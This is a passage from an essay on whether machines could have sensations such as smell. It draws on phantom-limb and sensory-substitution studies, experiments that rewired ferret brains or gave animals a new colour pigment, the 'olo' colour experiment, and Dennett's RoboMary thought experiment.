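In addition to recording her description, the researchers scanned her brain while she moved her phantom hands. The scans showed activity on both sides of the brain in premotor and parietal areas, which help to plan movements and keep track of the body, but none in the primary areas for touch and movement. The researchers also stimulated her brain with magnetic pulses from outside the head. Pulses over the primary areas and over the premotor and parietal areas both produced sensations in the phantom fingers and hand on the opposite side of her body.

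One explanation is that the human brain has a partly innate plan of the body, which includes hands whether or not they grow. Another is that she built up the sensations by watching other people move their limbs. Brugger and colleagues thought both might contribute. If watching was enough, her case is more like a sensation supplied by a different sense than one without any input.

Her case is the best evidence here that a sensation can arise without any past signals from its own receptors. It is weaker evidence about entirely new sensations, because she could already feel touch and movement in her upper arms and the rest of her body. Feeling something in a finger was new to her only in its location. In terms of step 1 of the argument from sensory experience, she had already had sensations close to the one she lacked.

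### What none of the cases removes

| Person | What was missing | What still worked | Earlier input from the usual source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-blind synaesthete | Normal S-cones | Other cones and the brain's colour areas | Partial |
| Ramachandran's blind patient | Sight | Touch and the visual areas of the brain | Yes, until his sight failed |
| Holbrook's participants | Their sense of smell, temporarily | Bulbs and smell areas | Yes, for decades |
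| Weiss's two women | Visible olfactory bulbs | Receptors and piriform cortex | Yes, by an unknown route |
| Brugger's participant | Forearms and legs | Touch elsewhere and the brain's map of the body | None from the missing parts |

If "sensory capacity" means having a working receptor at the time of the sensation, step 2 of the argument is very probably false. Holbrook's participants smelled something that was not there, and the blind man saw lights without usable eyes. A critic of machine sensation therefore needs more evidence than a machine's lack of a nose.

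These cases do not show that a machine without a nose could smell. In each one, the substitute signal reached a human brain, which has areas that evolved over millions of years in animals with working receptors. Ramachandran and Hubbard's explanation relies on such an area, since it assumes that V4 could produce the missing colours before the man's eyes had ever supplied them. The synaesthete lacked some of the usual input but had inherited the machinery for colour. A language model has neither the input nor the inherited machinery for smell, and an electronic nose has only a substitute for the input. Whether something else could replace the machinery is a separate question, and it matters for any robot that tries to produce a missing sensation in itself.

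Also, none of these people clearly has a sensation from a modality that was completely new to them. Testing a person born without smell, such as Kartik Chandra, would be more informative than testing Holbrook's participants. If stimulating his smell areas made him smell something for the first time, that would show that neither working receptors nor past experience of smelling is necessary. If he smelled nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, because his smell areas might have needed signals from the nose to develop, or the electrode might have been in the wrong place. Sobel's group says it is investigating whether people born without smell can learn to smell, but Medical Xpress does not report the method.

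## Camera images felt on the skin, and sight routed to the hearing brain

When Holbrook's electrode made people smell something like onions, the artificial signal went to the part of the brain that normally deals with smell. It is harder to say what a person should experience when a signal goes to a part that deals with another sense. If a camera's images reach a blind person through the skin, the person might see, or might only feel something on the skin and use that feeling to work out what is in front of the camera.

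At least three things could determine this: where the signal comes from, which brain area it reaches, and how it changes when the person moves. In ordinary sight, the three are linked. Light enters the eye, the signal goes to the visual cortex at the back of the brain, and the scene shifts when the head turns. Researchers can separate them by using sensory substitution, which delivers one sense's information through another, or by rerouting an animal's nerves.

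### A camera connected to a dental chair

The American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues presented the best-known substitution device in *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969). They built 400 vibrating pins into the back of a dental chair, according to a passage reproduced in *A vision substitution system*. The pins were 12 millimetres apart, in a 20-by-20 square that covered much of a person's back. A blind person sat in the chair and moved a television camera on a tripod. The equipment vibrated some pins and left others still to match the camera's picture, so a cup in front of the camera produced a rough cup shape on the skin.

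After extensive training with the device, six blind people could aim the camera around the room, zoom in, and locate and identify objects or people. Bach-y-Rita adds in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness* that blind users could find their way through rooms and halls and catch a ball rolling across a table. Catching the ball is the most impressive of these feats because the user has to reach for where the ball is about to be.

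Without being asked, the trained users said that the information seemed to come from in front of the camera rather than from the pins on their backs. The philosophers Hurley and Noë report in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* that this change can take as little as a few minutes. Users then describe objects as being at a distance, some partly hidden behind others, though they can probably still feel the vibrations if they focus on them.

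The change happened only when users controlled the camera themselves. If it stood still, or if someone else moved it, they felt only patterns on the skin. A likely reason is that the same pattern can have several causes. When a shape slides to the right across someone's back, the object may have moved right or the camera may have turned left. A user who has just turned the camera left knows that the turn caused the slide.

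Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, builds a theory on this idea, in which the brain tries to infer what is causing the stimulation and an object out in the room can be the best explanation. This would explain why people locate the cup in front of the camera, but it would not show that they see the cup, since people can also locate a barking dog across the street by its sound, without seeing it.

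### Light from sound

Some users of another device, the vOICe, do say that they see. The engineer Peter Meijer invented the device, which scans a camera's picture from left to right and turns it into sound, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound. In 2010 Ward and Meijer described two blind people who had used it for years. Both reported detailed visual experiences, which had developed within months of constant use and kept changing afterwards.

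Meijer (2013) quotes a user called PF, who went blind late in life. She saw only a grey fog through a small slit in her left eye until she used the device, which let her see white light shading through greys to black. She wrote that "it is definitely like looking at a black and white TV show". She had just heard about visual cortex implants, and did not think the flashes of light they produce were really different from what she saw with the device.

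This is much stronger testimony than that of the people in the dental chair, who reported where things were but did not report seeing light. However, both of Ward and Meijer's users had once been able to see. Their brains may have learned to produce remembered kinds of visual experience in response to certain sounds, and Ward and Meijer thought that earlier sight probably contributed. Ordinary sounds could also trigger the experiences when the users were not wearing the device, so Ward and Meijer suggested that the training had produced a kind of synaesthesia.

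Touch can have a similar effect. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* reports on 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people who trained for three months to identify geometric figures by touch. Seven of the blind participants said, unprompted, that they saw flashes of light that matched what they felt. Scalp recordings showed activity over the visual cortex in these seven but not in the other 11 blind participants, who had the same training. None of the sighted participants reported flashes.

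These results fit the idea that the brain area receiving a signal determines the kind of sensation. The signal came from the skin, but when it reached the visual cortex, people saw flashes. Seeing flashes is much simpler than seeing a cup, though, and if the seven participants could see when they were younger, memory could also explain the flashes.

### Feelings on the tongue

*Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia* (Kupers, Fumal and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment that suggests the opposite. It tested whether a visual cortex that has come to respond to another sense produces visual experiences or those of the other sense.

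Their participants learned to use a device that sends shapes to the tongue. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* describes a display of this type as a 3-centimetre square with 144 gold-plated contacts, which turn computer-drawn shapes into small electrical pulses. The tongue was a sensible choice because most blind people have years of practice with their fingers and ears, but hardly anyone, blind or sighted, has used their tongue in this way.

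After the training, Kupers and colleagues held a magnetic coil over the back of each participant's head and used pulses to briefly excite the nerve cells beneath it. A pulse over the visual cortex typically makes sighted people see a flash of light. Some of the blind participants instead felt something on the tongue, and where they felt it depended on which part of the visual cortex the researchers stimulated. Blindfolded sighted people who had learned the task equally well felt nothing on the tongue, so learning the task was not enough to produce the sensation.

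A similar effect occurs in the fingers. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) compared people blind from an early age with blindfolded sighted people. The sighted participants reported only flashes, while some of the blind participants, who read Braille, felt touches in their fingers. In an earlier experiment that Hurley and Noë describe, pulses over the visual cortex made people who had gone blind early misread Braille and report missing, extra or senseless dots. The pulses did not affect sighted people's sense of touch.

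Hurley and Noë say that a brain area shows "dominance" if it keeps producing its usual kind of experience when a new signal reaches it, and "deference" if the experience changes to suit the new signal. Dominance occurs in some people who have lost an arm. The brain area for the face lies next to the one for the arm, and signals from the face seem to spread into the area that the arm no longer uses. A touch on the cheek then also feels like a touch on the missing arm. In Kupers's blind participants, by contrast, the visual cortex showed deference, because it produced a feeling of touch.

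Age may explain some of the difference, because an area that has never received signals from the eyes may be free to take on a new role, while one that has received them for years may keep its old role. People who went blind at about 14 or 15 did not use their visual cortex to read Braille, and magnetic pulses did not disturb their reading. But these findings do not show dominance, because no signal from touch seems to have reached the visual cortex. Hurley and Noë think that even if age matters, someone still has to explain why a young brain can change the kind of experience an area produces.

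The tongue experiment is strong evidence that an area's position in the brain does not fix the sensation, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that the brain's processing fixes it. A visual cortex that has handled touch for years has different connections from one that has handled sight, and a pulse there may spread to the areas that normally deal with touch. Kupers and colleagues concluded that the sensation reflects the new source of the signal, but the source could have this effect by changing the cortex over time. Hurley and Noë accept that two people can have different activity in the same area, so deference does not mean that experience is independent of the brain.

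### Ferrets that respond to light with their auditory cortex

In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) cut the brain's relay for hearing off from its usual input in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the relay, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex through its normal connections.

In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to edges at a particular tilt. Cells that prefer the same tilt sit together, and in some places groups with different preferences meet around a point, like the blades of a pinwheel. Sharma and colleagues showed striped patterns to four rewired ferrets and found the same arrangement in the auditory cortex. These cells were as selective about tilt as cells in the visual cortex of normal ferrets. In two normal animals, the auditory cortex did not respond to the stripes.

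| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to striped patterns | None | Strong | Strong |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | None measured | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of cells connected to a single spot | About 4 | About 12 | About 12 |

The rewired cortex had larger groups of cells and a less regular map than the visual cortex, but signals from the eyes had clearly given it a good deal of ability to process images.

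von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested what such animals do with these signals. They worked with ferrets that had been rewired on only one side of the brain. Using the normal side, the ferrets learned to respond in one way to a light and in another way to a sound. The researchers then showed them lights in a part of the visual field that only the rewired side could handle. Although the signal went to the auditory cortex, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light.

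This is some evidence that the lights did not simply sound like noises to the ferrets, since a ferret that heard a noise should have given the response for sound. But it doesn't show that the lights looked like anything to them. A ferret could group the new signals with lights because they behave like lights, staying in one place and moving smoothly when the head turns. Similarly, a person in Bach-y-Rita's chair could learn to press a button marked "light" while feeling only vibrations. The philosopher Ned Block raised this sort of doubt with Hurley and Noë, who conceded that the ferret results don't rule it out and relied more on the human Braille readers, who can say what they feel.

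### How the signal changes as one moves

In the dental chair, the signal starts in the skin and goes to the brain areas for touch both before and after training, so neither its source nor its destination can explain why the chair should produce anything like sight. Hurley and Noë therefore look to movement, and argue that each sense has its own pattern of changes as a person moves. When someone walks towards a tree, it takes up more of the view, and walking around it brings its far side into sight. Blinking interrupts seeing but not hearing. Perceivers have practical knowledge of these patterns and use it all the time.

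In their view, this knowledge determines what kind of experience the person has. The images that a head-mounted camera sends to the skin change with the user's movements as they do in sight. The shape on the skin grows when the user walks forward and slides right when the user turns left. Someone who has learned to use these changes therefore perceives in a way like seeing. The theory also explains why users had to control the camera themselves, since they could not learn how the signal changes with their movements without making any.

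Hurley and Noë also cite evidence from goggles that swap left and right. In 1962 James Taylor described a man who wore a pair for a long time. At first his right hand looked as if it were on the left. After he had cycled a great deal, buildings on his left looked as if they were on the left again, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed. It looked normal only after he had practised reading. His eyes and nerves were connected as before, so Hurley and Noë conclude that his new skills changed how things looked.

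They think their theory explains more than a discovery about brain areas would. If someone says that activity in one part of the brain goes with seeing, people still want to know why it goes with seeing and not hearing. Hurley and Noë believe that nobody feels the need to ask this about the patterns of movement. That seems optimistic. A sceptic can easily accept that a camera user explores a room in the way a sighted person does and still wonder whether the room looks like anything to them. (Hurley and Noë deliberately leave aside why there is any experience at all.)

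### Still a kind of touch

In *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*, another philosopher, Prinz (2006), doubts that users of the skin device experience anything visual. He points out that people can already perceive distant things by touch, and that this is not like seeing. They feel the texture of a pavement through a cane and the surface of a road through a car, and they can tell roughly how far away a fire is from its heat on the skin. Prinz thinks that users have learned to infer automatically from touch where things are.

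He also asks whether someone born without a sense of smell could come to smell smoke by learning what a smoke alarm means. Surely they would just hear the alarm and know there was smoke. The example is good but slightly unfair to Hurley and Noë, because an alarm does not follow the patterns of smell. It gets no louder when the person sniffs, and may keep ringing when they hold their breath. A closer comparison would be a detector under the nose that beeps only during a sniff, and faster near the source. Most people would probably expect that, even after months of practice, the user would hear beeps and not smell smoke.

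Prinz also disputes the evidence from goggles. Someone who combs their hair in front of a mirror learns to move the comb above their own head, but the reflection still looks as if it is in front of them. Goggle wearers may likewise learn to reach left for something that still looks to be on the right. Brain studies of people who adapted to lenses that shift the view found the important changes in areas that deal with the body, not in the visual cortex. Even if movement did change how things look, it might only affect vision without being part of it. Seeing a speaker's lips can change the sound a listener seems to hear, but nobody concludes from this that seeing is part of hearing.

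The electrode in the nose is also a problem for Hurley and Noë, because Holbrook's participants smelled something when the current came on, without sniffing at anything or walking towards it. *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?* describes the common assumption behind such experiments, that stimulating the right areas of a conscious person's brain would be enough to produce any experience. Hurley and Noë could answer that the participants had learned the patterns of smell over decades and still knew them. This is a fair defence, but it implies that people acquire the ability to smell through movement and that the brain then produces each smell.

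Prinz is less convincing when he says that a report of visual experience from someone blind from birth would be weak evidence, because such a person could not recognise an experience as visual. If that is true, their failure to report a visual experience is also weak evidence that they didn't have one.

### The comparison with reading

Farina describes the debate as a stalemate in *Neither Touch nor Vision*. Block and Prinz hold that the experience stays in the sense that carries the signal, while Hurley and Noë hold that it switches to the sense the device replaces. Ward and Meijer's synaesthesia is one alternative. Auvray and Myin have suggested another, that the devices give people a new kind of perception.

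In *Reading the world through the skin and ears* (2012), Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray compared using these devices to reading. A practised reader sees black marks on a page but pays attention to what the words mean, and can still look at the typeface at any time. A Braille reader can follow the same story by touch. Both have learned to get the story through a sense they already had, rather than acquiring a new sense for stories. On this view, a person in the dental chair feels vibrations and, with training, learns to read them as a cup.

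The comparison with reading explains well why users can forget the vibrations and then notice them again, and why they need training. It is less convincing for users whose experience changes within minutes, since nobody learns to read that fast. The device may be easier to learn because its pins keep the layout of the picture, whereas the letters "cup" look nothing like a cup. The comparison also doesn't explain PF's white light, though a reader who vividly pictures a scene in a novel may come fairly close to it.

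### Coffee on a robot's casing

Suppose a robot has touch sensors in its casing, a program that processes their signals and, for the sake of argument, sensations of touch. Engineers could add a gas sensor in three ways. They could make the sensor drive pins that press on the casing, as in the dental chair. They could connect the sensor directly to the touch program, roughly as the surgeons connected the ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. Or they could send its readings as numbers to a program that has never been involved in sensation.

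| What decides the kind of sensation | Pins press on the casing | Sensor feeds the touch program | Readings arrive as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor where the signal starts | Touch | Smell | Smell, if there is any sensation |
| The part that receives the signal | Touch | Touch | Only information |
| Patterns of movement (Hurley and Noë) | Something like smell, with practice | Something like smell, with practice | Something like smell, with practice |
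| The sense that carries the signal (Block, Prinz, Deroy and Auvray) | Touch, and information about the coffee | Unclear | Only information |

The tongue experiment counts against one version of the view that a signal's source determines the sensation. In this version, the coffee is the source in every case, so the robot with pins should smell it too. The blind participants had learned to recognise shapes, but when a pulse excited their visual cortex, they felt something on the tongue, where the signal had entered the body.

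For Hurley and Noë, whether the robot can move matters more than how the engineers connect the sensor. Smell has its own pattern. It comes with each sniff, stops when the breath stops, and grows stronger near the source, but it hardly changes when the head turns. A robot could learn this pattern if it had a pump to draw in air and wheels to take it towards the coffee cup, but the sensor next to the cup could not, because it stays on the table.

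Even if that is right, it would probably explain only why the robot's experience was a smell, not why it was the smell of coffee. Broad's archangel had missed both. Lemon and coffee both grow stronger with a sniff and weaker with distance. Hurley and Noë hold that qualities within one sense also differ in their patterns of movement, only more subtly. This is somewhat plausible for ammonia, which makes people pull their heads back, but it is hard to think of any movement that separates two similar roasts of coffee, which many people can tell apart.

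The rewired ferrets give more reason to think that the robot whose sensor feeds the touch program might come to smell. If that program could reorganise itself as the ferrets' auditory cortex did, chemical signals might gradually make it better suited to odours. But the ferrets' auditory cortex was living cortex in an animal that presumably had experiences anyway, and nobody knows what the lights were like even for the ferrets.

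Unlike a ferret, a person could describe what the new input feels like. Kartik Chandra, who was born without a sense of smell, might wear a gas sensor that vibrated against his back each time he sniffed. If he said after a year that he could smell coffee, Prinz would reply that Chandra had no way to recognise a smell. That is true, but Chandra has felt touch all his life, so he could at least say whether the vibration still felt like touch.

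## Animals and people given a new kind of colour receptor

In the rewired ferrets, ordinary eyes sent signals to a part of the brain that does not normally receive them. When someone adds a gas sensor to a finished robot, by contrast, only the sensor is new. The closest biological parallel to this comes from colour vision. Researchers have given animals a light-sensitive pigment that they would not normally have, and have repaired receptors in people's eyes that had never worked.

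Suppose a treatment of this kind enables a man who confuses red with green to tell them apart. This new discrimination might be the only change, or tomatoes might also look a way that nothing has ever looked to him before, which would be a new quality. That quality might be the red that other people see or a colour unlike any of theirs.

A person can become able to tell two colours apart without experiencing a new colour. Peli (2020), in *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, describes a narrow strip of red filter that colour-blind drivers can stick across the top of their glasses. When they tilt their heads to look at a traffic light through the strip, a red light looks bright and a green one almost disappears. The drivers can then tell the lights apart, but they do it by brightness, which they could already see.

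### Why a new cone needs a comparison

Most people have three types of cone, the receptors for colour. They are called S, M and L cones because they respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths of light. But each type responds to a wide range of wavelengths, so a single cone cannot distinguish a change in colour from a change in brightness. *It's not easy seeing green* calls this the principle of univariance.

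Suppose, using invented numbers, that an M cone's response is 8 for each unit of green light and 4 for each unit of red. One unit of green and two units of red both produce a response of 8, so the brain cannot distinguish them from this cone alone. If there is also an L cone, whose response is 5 for each unit of green and 8 for each unit of red, green light always produces a larger response in the M cone and red light in the L cone, however bright the lights are.

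This helps only if a later cell compares the two responses. If the cell added them, it would get 13 for one unit of green and 12 for one unit of red, and a slightly brighter red would be indistinguishable from the green. An eye with a new type of cone would then be more sensitive to some wavelengths but no better at telling colours apart.

Women who carry the gene for a mild form of colour blindness can have four types of cone, which could in principle let them distinguish many lights that look identical to everyone else, but most cannot. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, the likely reason is that the cortex does not connect the extra cone's signal in a way that would allow it to be compared with those from the other three.

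### Mice with a human pigment

Mice normally have only S and M cones. UCSB's *Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007) describes how Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues inserted the human gene for the L pigment into a mouse X chromosome. Females have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off. A female with the mouse gene for the M pigment on one X chromosome and the human gene on the other therefore has M and L cones mixed together across her retina.

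The researchers chose females with roughly equal numbers of the two types. In each test, a mouse faced three lit panels and got a drop of soya milk for choosing the one that differed from the other two. Over tens of thousands of tests, the modified mice chose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Normal mice were right a third of the time, as expected from guessing.

The mice's brains were flexible enough to use a signal that no earlier mouse had received, even though mice had never evolved to compare M cones with L cones. But these mice had the human gene from conception, so their brains could develop around the new signal. A robot given a new sensor after it is built has not developed with that sensor's signal from the start.

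### Monkeys treated as adults

Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, tested whether an adult brain could do the same. They worked with squirrel monkeys. Some females have three types of cone, but males have only two because they lack the L pigment. National Geographic's *Gene therapy gives full colour vision to colour-blind monkeys* objects to press reports of a "cure" because two types are normal for males.

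The researchers trained two monkeys to find a patch of coloured dots among grey ones and touch it for a reward of juice. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkeys could not find the patch by brightness alone. The patch could be in any of three positions, and the researchers varied the strength of its colour to find the faintest colour each monkey could reliably detect. They tested 16 hues three times each, which took more than a year. The monkeys easily found blues and yellows, but always failed to find a certain blue-green and a certain red-violet, which look grey to an animal with only S and M cones.

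The researchers then injected a virus behind each monkey's retinas that carried the human gene for the L pigment. They estimated that between 15 and 36 per cent of the M cones began to make the L pigment as well, which changed the wavelengths these cones responded to. About 20 weeks after the injections, the monkeys started to find the blue-green and the red-violet patches. They could still find them more than two years later.

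The treated monkeys' new colour vision was fairly weak. On the researchers' scale of saturation, which measures how far a colour is from grey, the strongest colours in the test were at 0.11. They needed a saturation of about 0.08 to find the two colours they used to miss, while a female with three natural types of cone needed less than 0.03.

Mancuso and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Untreated males that took the tests at the same time continued to fail. A monkey that had received an earlier, ineffective version of the virus had not improved a year later, so the surgery alone was not responsible. The treated monkeys could also find the neighbouring blue-greens, so the treatment had not just shifted which blue-green looked grey to them.

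The monkeys improved at about the time the pigment reaches high levels in this species. If their brains had needed to grow new connections, the improvement should have been slower, so the researchers concluded that their brains had not rewired. They suggested that the monkeys used their existing circuits for telling blue from yellow. Those circuits compare S cones with M cones, and after the treatment some would have compared S cones with the altered cones instead.

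Altering the cones was more like changing what some of a machine's existing sensors detect than adding a new sensor. The cones were already connected to the brain, which was already comparing their signals with those of other cones. An electronic nose with a new coating on some of its sensors would still print labels, but someone would probably have to retrain its program before the labels were right. The monkeys' daily practice with rewards may have served as a kind of retraining.

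### What the monkeys might be seeing

Mancuso and colleagues say they cannot know whether the monkeys saw red and green for the first time. The monkeys now respond to colours they used to miss, but the experiment measured only which colours they could tell apart.

Some critics doubt that the monkeys gained full colour vision. Peli repeats an objection by Cornelissen and Brenner that an animal may be able to find a red disc and a green disc on a grey background without being able to tell the two discs apart. The objection is fair in general, but Peli is wrong to add that nobody tested whether the monkeys could tell such colours apart. The treated monkeys could also find the blue-green patch when the background was red-violet instead of grey, which requires that ability or one very like it.

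Another of Peli's arguments is harder to dismiss. If only part of the retina has the new pigment, a monkey could look at a patch first with the treated part and then with the untreated part, and notice the patch's brightness change, as the driver does with the strip of red filter. In one of the tested monkeys, however, the strongest response to red light came from an area covering about 80 degrees of the central retina. The monkey would have had to look well to one side of the screen to make this comparison, so the explanation is possible but not very likely.

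Practice probably doesn't explain the result either, because Mancuso's monkeys had practised for over a year before the treatment without improving on the two colours. Peli does describe an experiment in which ten people with poor colour vision practised a standard colour test at home for an average of 70 minutes. Five of them then got a perfect score, and several mentioned using brightness as a clue.

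Even if the monkeys were comparing three types of cone, they may not have seen a new colour. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* raises this possibility for both the mice and the monkeys, since better discrimination does not necessarily mean that the visual system has added a dimension to how it represents colour. The suggestion about old circuits shows one way this could happen. If some blue-yellow circuits contained altered cones and their neighbours did not, the two groups might respond differently to a red-violet patch, and the monkey might see a fine mottle of the blues and yellows it had always seen. It could then find the patch by its texture. The test with the red-violet background is some evidence against this, because the background would have been mottled too, but does not rule it out.

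### People whose cones had never worked

In the Science News article *Monkeys get full color vision*, the neuroscientist Bevil Conway said nobody knew whether the treatment would work in humans or whether they would enjoy it. He said that people who regain sight after losing it in childhood often find seeing confusing.

In *Seeing color following gene augmentation therapy in achromatopsia* (2023), McKyton, Marks Ohana and colleagues studied four people with a different condition, achromatopsia. Their cones had not worked since birth, so they saw with only their rods, in blurry shades of grey, much as Knut Nordby did. Each had received a working copy of the faulty gene in one eye, so the other eye could be used for comparison.

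These patients reported no dramatic change, although Jackson thought that Fred's extra colour would thrill people. According to Medical Xpress (2023), they took the tests one to three years after treatment, so they had had plenty of time to get used to any change.

However, they could detect a coloured stimulus with the treated eye that they could not detect with the other. They judged the lightness of different colours much the same with both eyes, as expected from rods alone, so they were probably not just noticing that some colours had become brighter.

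The patients were slow to find a coloured item among others, and became slower as the number of items grew. People with ordinary colour vision spot a red dot among green ones immediately, however many green ones there are. McKyton and colleagues concluded that the patients could perceive colour, but in a way that was "different and very limited" compared with other people.

Ayelet McKyton told Drug Discovery News that she had asked patients what they saw when she showed them something red. One said that it seemed to be on a different level from the screen, "like a different dimension". The patient may have been describing a new colour in the closest words available, since someone who has seen only greys has no other colours to compare with red. Or red may have looked closer or further away to this person, without any quality that other people would call a colour.

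Either way, the patient's report that red looked unlike the rest of the screen is better evidence of a new quality than anything the monkeys did. It is also evidence that the patient did not see red as others do. Ordinary red looks very different from green and similar to orange, while these patients seem to have seen only one faint difference from grey. A structuralist would say that such an isolated quality could not be red. Someone who rejects structuralism could say that it was a very weak red, though nothing the patients said suggests this.

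The patients may have seen red and not other colours because of their rods. According to ScienceAlert, rods respond particularly poorly to long wavelengths, so they may respond little to red objects but interfere with the repaired cones at other times. Another possibility is that the visual cortex had developed for so long without cone signals that it could no longer make much use of them.

The monkeys were also adults, but they had been comparing two types of cone all their lives, whereas the patients had never compared any. The monkeys' success is therefore consistent with this second explanation, in which the brain has to practise comparing cones when it is young. That explanation remains a guess, though, because the repaired cones might simply have sent a weak signal.

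Other trials had similarly mixed results. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, researchers scanned four children aged 10 to 15 before and after treatment. After treatment, the visual cortex of two children showed new signals from cones, in a pattern that the untreated patients did not have. The review *Gene Therapy for Achromatopsia* reports another trial in which only 6 of 23 participants improved on measures of colour vision, although 21 gave more positive answers about their sight and quality of life.

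### A colour called olo

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) made existing receptors, without adding or repairing any, send the brain a combination of signals that ordinary light cannot produce. Any light that excites M cones also excites L or S cones, because the M cones' range lies between the other two and overlaps with both. The researchers wanted to excite the M cones alone, and they named the resulting colour "olo".

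The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each observer's retina and identified each one's type. A system then tracked the eye's tiny movements and fired about 100,000 weak laser pulses a second at the chosen cones. The observer saw a small coloured square, less than a degree across (about the width of a little finger at arm's length), slightly to one side of where they were looking.

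Five people with normal colour vision made 222 colour matches across all the colours tested. Three were co-authors, who knew the purpose of the study but not which condition they were seeing. The square alternated between the laser's colour and an adjustable one, and the observer turned dials until the two looked the same. Even the purest blue-green light was paler than olo, so all the observers who attempted this match had to mix white light into olo before the two matched. When the researchers aimed the pulses two cones off target, the observers saw only the laser's natural colour.

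The colour-blind synaesthete never took this kind of matching test, which gives good evidence that olo lies outside the normal range. It is less clear that olo is radically different from familiar colours. Optics & Photonics News' *A New Color Comes into View* calls it completely new and, in the next sentence, a blue-green of unparalleled saturation. The observers called it "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the closest pure light.

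Olo probably isn't novel in Macpherson's sense, because the observers had familiar names for its hue. The matches don't quite settle this, because adding white light can shift a colour's hue slightly, and the observers may have matched the hue of diluted olo rather than olo itself. Fong and colleagues also estimate that two-thirds of the light the cones caught went to neighbours of the intended cone, so nobody has yet seen the colour that M cones produce by themselves.

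I think olo is best described as a new shade of a familiar hue. Hume's man imagined a missing shade between two blues he had seen, while these observers saw a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen before. Someone who has seen blue-greens of increasing saturation could probably imagine roughly how the next one would look, but nobody could imagine even roughly a hue unlike any they had seen.

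### What the animals' choices leave open

| Who | New discrimination | New quality | Same quality as others have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice with the human L pigment | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Monkeys treated as adults | Yes, though weaker than natural colour vision | Unknown | Unknown |
| People treated for achromatopsia | Yes, with the treated eye | Probably, from their descriptions | Probably not |
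| Observers of olo | Yes, they could tell it from ordinary lights | A new shade, but probably not a new hue | Not tested, though they used similar names |

Even careful experiments leave the two unknowns for the animals, because a monkey can answer only by choosing. Its choice shows that two things differ for it in some way, but not what the difference is like. Researchers could learn more by training a monkey to pick whichever of two colours looks more like a third, and using its answers to draw a similarity space. If that space gained a dimension after treatment, and the new dimension behaved like a colour and not like a texture, that would be fair evidence of a new quality for anyone who already believes that monkeys have colour experiences. Peli also wants a test of how colours appear to the animals, although he warns that even a well-designed one would reveal little about what they perceive.

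It is harder to tell whether the treated monkey sees the same red as a female with three natural types of cone, because matching maps would show that it does only if structuralism is true.

A person can at least say whether something looks new, and Fong and colleagues suggest an experiment that would use this. Their laser could stimulate some of a colour-blind person's cones as if they contained the missing pigment, imitating the monkeys' treatment without surgery. Fong told Live Science, in *Scientists hijacked the human eye*, that such a person might learn to use the new signals. The researchers could switch the effect on and off within a few seconds and ask what had changed. If the person described a mottle of blue and yellow, that would be a good reason to think the monkeys had seen one too.

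## Robots that induce the missing state, and brains rebuilt in silicon

Mancuso's monkeys got their new signal from an injection, and the observers of olo got theirs from a laser. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that could write the missing signal into its own memory without outside help. He named it RoboMary, after the colour scientist in Jackson's thought experiment, and described it in *Sweet Dreams* (2005).

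Dennett wanted to weaken the belief that Mary could not work out what red is like before leaving her room. He pointed out that someone who has never seen or touched a triangle can learn from a few words what to expect, and then recognize one immediately. Describing red might take billions of words, but Mary is patient enough to read a treatise of ten billion. Philosophers tend to answer that no words could express what red is like, and Dennett asked them to prove it. It is still hard to picture what Mary would do with all those words, but a robot makes this easier because a reader can follow which numbers it changes.

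### RoboMary's registers

RoboMary is a standard Mark 19 robot, except that her cameras are black-and-white. The rest of her hardware is ready for colour. A Mark 19 stores the colour of each point in its view as a number in a register, a small piece of memory, using a code with a million shades. While she waits for colour cameras, RoboMary learns everything about how other Mark 19s see. For example, she can put a ripe banana in front of a robot with colour cameras and compare its internal and external responses with her own.

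She then writes some software. When her cameras show a banana, the software looks up the numbers that Mark 19s normally store for a ripe banana and puts them into her registers at the right points. She checks her registers against those of other robots looking at the same objects and corrects any errors. When her colour cameras arrive, she turns off the software, opens her eyes and notices no difference, so she has to check that someone has installed the cameras.

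For smell, we can imagine a robot designed to smell but delivered without its gas sensor. Its odour registers work but always read zero. The robot learns which numbers coffee produces in other robots of the same model, and writes those numbers into its own registers whenever its camera shows a cup of coffee. If Dennett is right, coffee will smell no different to the robot once engineers fit the sensor.

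The robot would make more mistakes with smells than RoboMary makes with colours. A grey picture of a banana is a fairly good guide to its colour, but a picture of a cup of coffee does not show how dark the roast is or whether the milk has gone off. Even so, the robot would need to induce the right smell only once to learn what that smell is like.

An obvious objection is that RoboMary cheats by giving herself the experience. Dennett replied that Mary may use her imagination however she likes, and that RoboMary is doing the same, since she adds no hardware. Mary could also have experienced colour in her room by rubbing her closed eyes or stimulating her own brain with magnetic pulses. Suppose she announces that she has managed to imagine red, and then picks the red circle out of three. Either she has worked out what red is like without experiencing it, or imagining red counts as experiencing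 it. If imagining counts, Dennett thought, the claim that nobody can know red without experiencing it is trivially true by definition.

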